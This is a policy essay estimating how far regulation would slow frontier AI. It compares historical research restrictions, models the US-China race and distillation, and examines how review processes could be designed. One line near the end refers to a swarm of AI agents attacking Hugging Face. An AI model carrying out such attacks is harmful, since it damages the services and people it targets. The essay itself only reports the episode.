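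Yamanaka's team listed 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells and inserted them into mouse cells one at a time, but none worked alone. When a colleague inserted all 24 together, a few colonies of stem cells grew. By leaving out one gene at a time, the team found that four were enough. Yamanaka had expected the project to take 10, 20 or 30 years, or longer.

The substitute for human embryonic stem cells also depended on research on those cells. Scientists needed 17 years to get from mouse embryonic stem cells to human ones, but only one year to repeat Yamanaka's mouse result in human cells. Yamanaka says that Thomson's work had already shown how to grow such cells and what they should look like, and that his team could never have made the human version without it. If every country had banned human embryonic stem cell research in 1998, the substitute would probably have arrived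 later.

The American limits may have encouraged scientists to adopt the new method, since they could study reprogrammed cells with federal money and without a second laboratory. The limits contributed much less to the method's invention.

A similar test began in January 2026, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped paying for work with human fetal tissue. Its director wants researchers to use computer models and organoids, miniature organs grown from a patient's cells. According to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), the International Society for Stem Cell Research still considers fetal tissue the gold standard for studying how human organs form. The NIH spent $53 million on 77 such projects in 2024, less than half its 2018 spending, so scientists were already using less fetal tissue before the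 ban.

### Licences and bans in animal research

Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act of 1986 requires separate licences for the experimenter, the project and the building. Officials grant a project licence only if the expected benefit outweighs the harm to the animals. The act now covers octopuses and squid as well as vertebrates. EU Directive 2010/63 set similar rules across Europe. It requires scientists to use a recognised method without live animals where one exists, and it bans almost all experiments on great apes. An authority must decide on a complete application within 40 working days, or 55 if the project is complex.

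Good estimates of how much research these licences prevent are hard to find. The licences clearly don't prevent most of it, since scientists in Great Britain carried out about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2023. A British project licence can last five years and cover a whole programme of experiments, so researchers don't have to wait for a new licence before each one.

Some scientists have moved abroad. Nikos Logothetis, a well-known neuroscientist who experimented on monkeys in Germany, announced in 2020 that he was moving his work to Shanghai. But he had spent years in conflict with animal-rights activists, so his case is weak evidence about the effect of licensing alone.

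The EU was stricter about cosmetics. It banned animal tests of finished products in 2004 and of ingredients in 2009. Since 2013 it has also banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals elsewhere to meet EU cosmetics rules, so companies could not simply move the tests abroad. Laboratories replaced the rabbits in skin irritation tests with layers of human skin cells grown in a dish. The 2013 ban took effect even though there was no full replacement for animal tests of some long-term effects, such as damage to fertility. Companies could keep selling products made from ingredients that already had safety data, so the burden fell mainly on new ingredients.

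The cosmetics ban also conflicted with the EU's chemicals rules, which can require animal tests to protect factory workers who handle an ingredient. In 2023 an EU court confirmed that the rules can require these tests even for ingredients used only in cosmetics. AI welfare rules could similarly conflict with mandatory safety tests.

### The last research chimpanzees

NIH retired about 310 chimpanzees in 2013 and kept 50 in reserve for emergencies. In November 2015 it decided to retire those too. In Scientific American's *NIH to Retire All Research Chimpanzees*, NIH director Francis Collins said the need for chimpanzee research had "essentially shrunk to zero". Since 2013 the agency had received one application to use chimpanzees, and the applicant withdrew it.

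Scientists knew that NIH had set very strict criteria, so one application in two years is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems. Frankie Trull, who heads a group that supports animal research, asked why NIH would permanently give up a resource it had kept for emergencies. Still, if many researchers had badly needed chimpanzees, at least a few more would probably have applied.

US protection for captive chimpanzees threatened at least one research project that might have saved many more in the wild. In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave captive chimpanzees endangered-species protection, which forbids stressful experiments unless they benefit wild ones. Peter Walsh, a disease ecologist at the University of Cambridge, said this had jeopardised his work on an Ebola vaccine, even though the vaccine was meant to save wild chimpanzees. Gabon was the only other country that allowed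 such trials.

NIH kept using other primates, according to AFP's *US government ends research on all chimpanzees* (2015), so some harm may have moved from chimpanzees to monkeys. In 2022, Congress dropped the requirement that companies test a new drug on animals before trying it on people, and in September 2026 NIH announced five initiatives to replace animal models with methods based on human biology.

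None of this protection required legal personhood. New York's highest court ruled in 2022 that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, was not a person who could challenge her confinement, and Colorado's supreme court ruled similarly on five elephants in 2025. But every American state had already made serious cruelty to animals a felony by 2014, and Congress added a federal cruelty law in 2019.

### What ethics committees cost in time

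From the 1930s to 1972, US government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated so they could study the disease. Congress responded in 1974 by making committee review a condition of federal funding for research on people. The committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, checks that the risks are reasonable and that participants can give informed consent. Its members must include someone who is not a scientist and someone from outside the institution.

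Approval times vary widely, even for identical research. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes an observational study of brain injuries, in which doctors only recorded what happened to patients. The median wait for approval was 114 days, but centres in Serbia and Romania got it in one day, and a centre in Britain waited 535. The risk to patients can hardly have differed that much, so most of the variation must come from procedure. A slow committee may be more careful, but it would probably find little more in an observational study after the first few months.

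Delays get worse when a study needs approval from many committees. A quarter of the European centres waited more than 224 days. If committees decide independently, a study that needed ten such centres would have a 6 per cent chance (0.75¹⁰) of getting them all approved within that time.

Review is often a small part of the delay. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that in an American study at 14 sites, researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their application, the committees took 14 days to review it, and the researchers took another 30 days to start after approval. An instant decision would have shortened the process by about a sixth. Researchers in a genetics network spent an average of 100 days preparing their applications and waited 11 to 90 working days for approval, according to *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine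 Projects*. The site with the fastest approval had first spent several years discussing its plans with the committee's leaders, so its official waiting time understates how long the process took.

American regulators have tried to reduce duplication by having one committee review a study for all its sites. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* explains that separate local reviews were costly and sometimes contradicted each other. They may not have protected patients better either. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites Jerry Menikoff, then a senior federal official for research ethics, who argued that responsibility becomes diffuse when many committees review the same study.

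Evidence on whether central review saves time is mixed. In the European brain injury study, central review took 138 days and local review took 50, though the countries that used each system may have differed in other ways. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial in which the shared committee needed 11 months to approve the first hospital but only about one month for each later one. Local committees usually take about two months for comparable studies, so ten working in parallel would probably have finished long before that trial's second hospital was approved, unless one was badly delayed. The paper also cites research on industry trials in which shared committees took a fifth as long as local ones, so that first approval may have been unusually slow.

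### Protection or procedure?

Legal protections for research subjects stopped work when scientists had no other place, funding source or method available. Walsh's vaccine trial came close to that situation. American stem cell scientists could find private donors or foreign partners, and cosmetics companies could use cultured skin. In those cases, protection mainly changed who did the research or how, and slowed the work for a few years.

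Some of the delay came from procedure and protected nobody. Stem cell scientists had to keep federal and private work apart, which made them buy a second set of equipment but saved no embryos, because they could still lawfully destroy embryos with private money. The freeze on grants before August 2001 and the 535-day approval in Britain were also procedural delays. The fall in American work on deriving new stem cell lines, however, resulted directly from protecting embryos, and a more efficient procedure would not have prevented it.

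Strong protection would probably slow research more than it has in these cases, because legislators tend to protect research subjects when doing so disrupts little work. NIH gave up its chimpanzees after scientists had largely stopped asking for them. The EU banned animal testing for cosmetics but not for medicines. Nobody has tried a broad ban on something a large industry still needed every day, as a strict limit on modifying AI systems would be.

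### Changing the subject instead of the research

AI developers may be able to make experiments on a model acceptable by training it not to express distress, or by choosing a design that experts consider unlikely to be conscious. Scientists who experiment on chimpanzees don't have a similar option, because they can't make the animals less sentient.

Stem cell research had one such attempt in 2004, when William Hurlbut, a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, proposed switching off a gene before creating an embryo-like cluster of cells, so that the cluster could never develop into a baby. Scientists could then take stem cells from it without, in his view, destroying an embryo. Researchers soon showed in mice that the method could work. Critics replied that he was proposing to create a disabled embryo and then kill it. Developers who trained a model never to object would invite the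 same criticism. Unlike Hurlbut's method, which at least changed what the cells could become, training away signs of distress might change only what people can observe.

If the law did not accept such changes, developers would be worse off than stem cell scientists, because the protected system is also their product. Yamanaka wanted cells that could treat patients, whether or not they came from an embryo. A developer barred from retraining its model can't get a better model by studying something else.

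Farming is closer to AI in this respect, since the protected animal is what the farmer needs. When the EU banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012, farmers had had more than 12 years to prepare. They rebuilt their barns and went on selling eggs. Britain banned fur farming altogether, which ended the industry there because nobody can farm mink for fur without killing them. The effect of AI protections would similarly depend on whether they changed how developers could train models or prohibited training.

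As with device approvals, the same wait would delay AI proportionally more because its development cycles are short. The European median wait of 114 days adds about 6 per cent to a five-year clinical study, but would add 62 per cent to a six-month AI development cycle if all work stopped. A substitute that took as long as Yamanaka's would take seven years, or about 14 of these cycles.

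## Would competitors cancel out the delay?

If a law held American developers back by a few months, foreign competitors would probably cancel little of the delay, because Chinese developers are about half a year behind and owe part of their progress to American models. Foreign competitors could cancel much more of a delay of a year or longer. People who think competition makes rules pointless also argue that developers would move abroad, or that governments would drop the rules for fear of losing to other countries. Moving looks difficult for a company that trains frontier models, but that fear already affects which laws pass.

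### What a follower can cancel

Suppose a law delays American developers by three months in reaching a new level of capability, while a Chinese developer seven months behind them keeps its old pace. The American developers still get there first, so the world gets the capability three months late. If the law delays them by a year, the Chinese developer gets there first, and the world gets the capability seven months late instead of twelve. The delay to the world's best model is therefore the leader's delay or the follower's original lag, whichever is shorter.

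The less a law slows the leader, the longer the leader stays ahead. If the law slows the leader by a fraction *s* and the follower not at all, a follower *g* years behind catches up after *g* ÷ *s* years. A follower seven months behind catches up in 14 months if the leader slows by half, and in nearly six years if the leader slows by 10 per cent. It takes 29 years in the earlier example, where the developer moves 20 of its 1,000 researchers to compliance and slows by 2 per cent.

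American competitors don't affect these calculations, because a law would bind all of them. They do matter when a company halts voluntarily. When OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026, other American developers could continue theirs.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known formal model of how competition affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (all useful ones). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

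A losing team's payoff depends on "enmity", *e*. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so it will take any risk to win. At an enmity of one-half, losing to a safe rival is worth half as much as winning safely, so the second-placed team won't cut its precautions below half the leader's level to get ahead.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. If it is *L* months ahead, full precautions would take *F* months and the enmity between the teams is *e*, it takes a share of *L* ÷ (*e* × *F*) of them, up to 1. With a seven-month lead, 12 months of full precautions and an enmity of 1, the leader takes 58 per cent of them, which leaves a 42 per cent chance of disaster. If full precautions took only six months, the leader could take them all and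 still win.

More competitors make this worse because they shrink the lead. If teams' capabilities are spread at random across a 12-month range, the leader is on average four months ahead with two teams but only two months ahead with five. Armstrong and his coauthors also found, to their surprise, that teams can become more reckless when they know more about each other's capabilities.

The model assumes that every precaution slows development. But some of OpenAI's safety work in 2026 probably helped development, and a leader would do that kind of work whatever its rivals did. The model also treats the follower's capability as fixed. If the follower learns from the leader, a slower leader slows the follower too, so caution puts the leader at less of a disadvantage.

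### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped the unconditional promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

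That is close to what the race model predicts, since caution would now reduce the company's lead. But Anthropic still suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, so competition seems to deter an open-ended pause more than a short one. The episode is also weak evidence against laws, since a law, unlike one company's promise, can bind rivals too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later applied the same reasoning to countries. In a September essay that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. His argument is correct if Chinese developers would keep their present pace without American models to learn from.

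### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, had already scored 146.8, which puts DeepSeek about seven and a half months behind.

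The gap may have narrowed since. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, match closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. War on the Rocks notes that the American lead on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent, though these percentages can't be converted into months.

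Part of the disagreement comes from two ways of measuring a gap, which scaling01 distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking measure is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking measure is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models of 2026 four months behind by the backward-looking measure, with a gap of 8 index points. At 14 points a year, closing that gap takes nearly seven months. Estimating how soon a rival could replace a stalled leader requires the forward-looking figure.

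Release dates also understate the US lead. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to it, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between compute and capability, ChinaTalk reports. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

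On that estimate, copying cuts a 13-month lead in half, to about the gap that Epoch AI observes.

Distillation works well because American developers now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning, and a competitor can train directly on the results. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's strongest model. CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask the model it is copying.

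The scale has grown quickly. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months.

Distillation is one kind of fast-following, which means catching up cheaply by using a leader's outputs, methods and proven ideas. Followers can also wait for training data to get cheaper, hire people who know what worked, or learn from a leader's success that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite limited public information.

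Some sources doubt that copying matters this much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a very good start, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the reported campaigns very mixed. The estimates on the other side are also less independent than they look, because Saif Khan, who told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, also coauthored the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues).

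Anthropic's new barriers against distillation now offer a better test of how much copying matters. The company says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the barriers hold and Chinese models still keep pace through 2027, copying mattered less than the institute thinks.

### What would halving American compute do?

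Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds 3.25 months. A law that halved the compute American developers could use for research would leave them with eight times as much as their rivals and a lead of 9.75 months from compute. If fast-following still recovered 6.5 months, the actual lead would shrink from 6.5 months to 3.25.

However, fast-following might recover less than before, because a slower leader leaves less to copy. The last column of the table assumes that fast-following always recovers half of the lead from compute.

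| Scenario | American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate | 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| American compute halved | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| American compute halved, Chinese compute doubled | 4 times | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.3 months |
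| American compute halved, Chinese compute cut by two-thirds | 24 times | 14.9 months | 8.4 months | 7.5 months |

If copying recovers half, Chinese developers slow down too. They would be 4.9 months behind a leader who is 3.25 months late, so they would reach each level about 1.6 months later than otherwise.

Access to chips changes the result more than copying does. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of next year, through legal purchases, smuggling and, above all, renting abroad. If Chinese developers lost access to all of these chips, the American lead would be longer than it is today, even if American developers had half the compute. In practice, Chinese developers would keep the chips they had already bought, so the loss would be smaller at first.

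A halving delays a developer by only about three months because progress doesn't depend on chips alone. The estimate implies that more chips, better chips and better software together multiply a developer's effective computing power by about 13 a year, so a developer that loses half of it soon recovers. But with fewer chips, researchers can run fewer experiments, which might slow improvements in software. In that case, the delay would start at 3.25 months and grow.

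The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US compute at five times China's, not 16 times. That figure may not be comparable, since it seems to cover whole countries and not just the leading developers. But if five were the right figure for the leading developers, halving it would leave the United States 4.3 months ahead before accounting for copying. If copying gained China 6.5 months, China would then be about two months ahead.

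### Holding models back before release

A law could also delay the release of finished models without restricting research. Suppose a Chinese developer matches each American model six months after its release. If an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it at once, the Chinese version arrives in July. If the law makes the American developer wait until July, the Chinese version arrives the following January. Customers still see a six-month gap between the two releases, but the American developer's lead, measured from when it finished the model, has grown from six months to a year.

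That is the optimistic case. If the Chinese developer is six months behind and doesn't need the American model, it still finishes its own in July, and both models come out at the same time. The American developer is really still six months ahead, but its customers can no longer see that lead. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it. It accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of that revenue would go to Chinese companies.

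Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *How to pace the US frontier* to argue that slowing American developers would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

### The case that restrictions would fail

Theft could erase the lead in a day. If spies copied the weights of an unreleased model, a rival would have that model without doing any of the work to develop it. The only benefit of the leader's caution would be that the stolen model was weaker than it might have been.

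The military stakes make governments less willing to rely on uncertain estimates. War on the Rocks argues that the American armed forces depend on the country's lead in frontier models, and that distillation undermines that lead. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese experiments on Western models from 2023 and 2024, and says China can now do at least that much. A lead of 3.25 months might be enough for economic purposes but too small for military ones, particularly if AI systems start to do most AI research and a small lead grows by itself.

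Open-weight models limit what any national law can achieve, because no government can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. An American rule meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for two years would fail after seven months if a Chinese open-weight model had the same ability by then.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI could eventually raise economic output by several orders of magnitude, which would give every government a huge incentive to remove restrictions and every company a huge incentive to evade them. They expect controls on AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has worked imperfectly, than like the regulation of nuclear power. Their historical example is England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took workers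 and machinery abroad from the 1780s, and Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s.

They also point out that better software weakens any limit on compute. One estimate they cite is that the computing needed for a given result halves every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^26 in two and a half years. Many more companies could then train it, and inspectors would find the training much harder to notice.

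This is a good argument against expecting restrictions to hold for decades, but a weaker one against expecting a delay of months. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, though they consider it unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether.

### Where Europe's crop research went

Genetically modified crops show what happens when one region stops approving a technology that others welcome. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, because several member governments refused to consent until there were rules on labelling and tracing. Applications for field trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, according to a 2003 review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 60 per cent of the companies the Centre surveyed had cancelled research projects.

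Other countries kept growing genetically modified crops during Europe's freeze. Farmers planted about 28 million hectares in 1998 and 81 million in 2004, mostly in the Americas. The freeze therefore did little to stop the technology, though it may have slowed it somewhat. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

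The best-known departure, by the German company BASF, came long after the freeze. The EU took more than 13 years to approve BASF's Amflora, a potato modified to produce starch for industry, and did so only in 2010. In January 2012 BASF announced that it would stop developing crops intended solely for the European market and move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina. It cut about 140 European jobs but kept research sites in Berlin and Ghent.

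BASF followed its customers to the Americas. It blamed the move on a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians, so slow approval was only part of the reason.

Europe has loosened its rules slowly. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods. In December 2025, more than 21 years after the freeze ended, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants with small edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. So a region can accept a loss of research for a long time before competition leads it to change its rules.

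### What ties a frontier developer to a place?

An AI developer has less to gain from leaving than BASF did, because it wants to sell in the markets that regulate it. The American state laws apply wherever a developer is based, so moving its head office to Singapore would not exempt it. Relocating would only avoid rules that depend on where a developer trains its models.

Developers can easily move training to another country. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in their luggage. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

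However, 300 servers with eight chips each hold 2,400 chips, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000. Few places have that many to spare. Amazon says it can't meet its customers' demand for computing power this year or next. A developer could build its own data centre abroad, but that can take years. Relocation would therefore be a poor response to a halt of a few months, but it makes more sense if a company expects the rule to last longer than the construction.

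The American government could also stop the chips from leaving the country. When it threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. If the American government can influence a foreign country's exports in this way, it could presumably refuse to let a domestic developer ship 100,000 chips overseas to avoid a law.

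Cheap electricity is not enough to attract developers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this can't make up for its lack of advanced chips. Staff also tend to stay where they are. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. They had good reasons to stay, since Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as the leading American developers. They might move more readily to London or Toronto if their employer moved there and paid them the same.

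A lasting American limit on training would be more likely to change where developers build their next data centres than to make them abandon existing ones.

### Fear of losing

Competition can also prevent a delay by stopping the law from passing. American technology companies have for years cited competition from China to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the country was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". After the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in 2026, he argued against slowing the country down with excessive regulation.

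A larger lead might not end this fear. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear is as much psychological as technical, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Mint reports the view that even if a pause were feasible, it could not last, because the United States and China each desperately fear falling behind the other. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that Beijing rejected Amodei's call to slow the frontier, and that the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". But China takes some AI risks seriously. It already has a registration rule for public chatbots and is planning more regulation of its own.

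Fear of China hasn't stopped American states from passing AI laws either, perhaps because those laws require so little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls their typical requirements relatively cheap. Stricter proposals have done worse. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, for example, though fear of China wasn't its opponents' only objection.

American policy on chips doesn't fit the claim that every month counts. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House. By the arithmetic above, cutting Chinese developers off from American chips would add about five months to the lead (3.25 × log₂ 3), whereas the voluntary federal review of new models delays a release by a month at most.

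## How much does the delay depend on the way a rule is designed?

A 60-day government review can delay a model by two months or by two weeks, depending on when the review starts. The delay also depends on the number of reviewers. When the American drug regulator hired more of them in the 1990s, approval times fell by about half. Good design can't shorten the delay in this way if the purpose of a rule is to slow development. In 2026 a chief executive and two members of Congress called for such rules, while a large group of AI company employees asked only for the tools that would make a slowdown possible.

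### When the review starts

Suppose a developer spends 45 days testing a finished model. A 60-day review delays the release by 60 days if it starts after those tests, but by only 15 days if it starts on the same day as them. A review of *R* days that runs alongside *T* days of testing adds *R* − *T* days, or nothing if the review is shorter than the tests. The voluntary federal test of up to 30 days would not delay this developer if evaluators got the model on the day its own tests began.

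However, developers often change a model while they test it. If engineers repair a fault on day 30 and the reviewers have to start again, the review ends on day 90 and adds 45 days instead of 15. An authority could avoid most of this extra delay by repeating only the tests that the repair might affect.

### Reviewers, deadlines and criteria

Decisions also take longer when the reviewers are busy. Suppose an agency takes a month on average to review a model, so it can review 12 a year. Models arrive at irregular times and some take longer to review than others, so a queue forms well before submissions reach 12 a year. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to decision is 1 ÷ (*c* − *a*) years, where *c* is the number of models the agency can review in a year and *a* is the number that arrive.

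| Models submitted per year | Average time if the agency can review 12 | Average time if it can review 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 1.3 months |
| 9 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 11 | 12 months | 3 months |

With 11 models a year, increasing capacity by a quarter cuts the average time from a year to three months. Finding the staff may be harder than paying them. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. He would like private testing bodies with independent standards to do some of the work, but warns that credit-rating agencies paid by banks gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

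The effect of a deadline for reviewing a model depends on what happens when the agency misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, the deadline caps the delay, but an overworked agency may let a dangerous model through. If nothing happens, the deadline is only a target. An agency can also avoid missing the deadline by rejecting the application on the last day.

With published criteria, the first developer of a new kind of model would avoid some of the extra wait that pioneering medical devices faced. Legislators can limit the damage from later rule changes by exempting training runs already under way. Informal orders like those of June 2026 offer neither protection. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent and less stable than a statute.

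### The drug-review fees of 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs and spend the money on staff. In return, the agency accepted targets for 1997 of deciding on 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 per cent of urgent ones within six. It hired roughly 600 more people. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

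The fees probably don't account for the whole drop, since approval times had begun to fall before 1992 and companies learned to submit more complete applications. But a fall of 13 months is large, and it happened while the agency still required proof that drugs work.

Researchers disagree about whether faster review made drugs less safe. The auditors found that 3.1 per cent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 per cent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. With so few withdrawals, one or two drugs could account for the difference. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. The same year, the economist Tomas Philipson and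 colleagues estimated that earlier access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. They did not count harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the deadline caused the problem, not the extra staff. An AI authority could hire enough reviewers to decide quickly and still let them spend longer reviewing a worrying model.

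A frontier developer could easily afford the fees to fund a review office. An office with 200 staff at 500,000 dollars each would cost 100 million dollars a year, or 10 million per model if it reviewed ten. The developer in the earlier example loses 77 million dollars in sales for each week of delay, or 11 million a day, so the fee would pay for itself if it shortened the wait by one day. However, an agency funded by a handful of companies might hesitate to refuse them approval.

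### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. No law backed the request, but scientists apparently followed it. The halt lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk.

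In June 1976, NIH turned the precautions into guidelines for the scientists it funded. That summer Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected. In July the city council stopped such work for three months and later extended the ban. A board of residents, most of them not scientists, questioned experts for months and recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The council wrote these into an ordinance in February, ending a halt that had also lasted about seven months.

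Experiments then showed that the weakened laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to survive in people. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

The guidelines hindered some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. The start-up Genentech faced looser rules because it built its insulin gene from chemicals. It announced that September that bacteria had produced human insulin. The guidelines helped decide who succeeded and by which method, but they hardly delayed the product, which the FDA approved in 1982.

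Genentech was founded in 1976, the year the guidelines were issued, and Biogen opened in Cambridge in 1982. Cambridge now has one of the world's largest concentrations of biotechnology companies. A short halt and strict early rules therefore need not ruin an industry, though the city's growth isn't evidence that they helped, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

Frontier AI differs from recombinant DNA in two ways that make a similar outcome less likely. First, hardly any company had money at stake in 1974. Second, years of safe experiments with the same bacteria justified looser rules, but each new frontier model can do things its predecessor couldn't, so a good safety record with one model is weaker evidence about the next.

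### The calls of 2026

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because a company that slows down alone would fall behind its competitors.

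*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress now, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at a global agreement. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

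Delaying advanced AI by a year or two would require a much larger slowdown than any AI law in force causes. If critical capabilities are two years away at the present rate, a one-year delay would require progress to be a third slower, and a two-year delay would require it to be half as fast.

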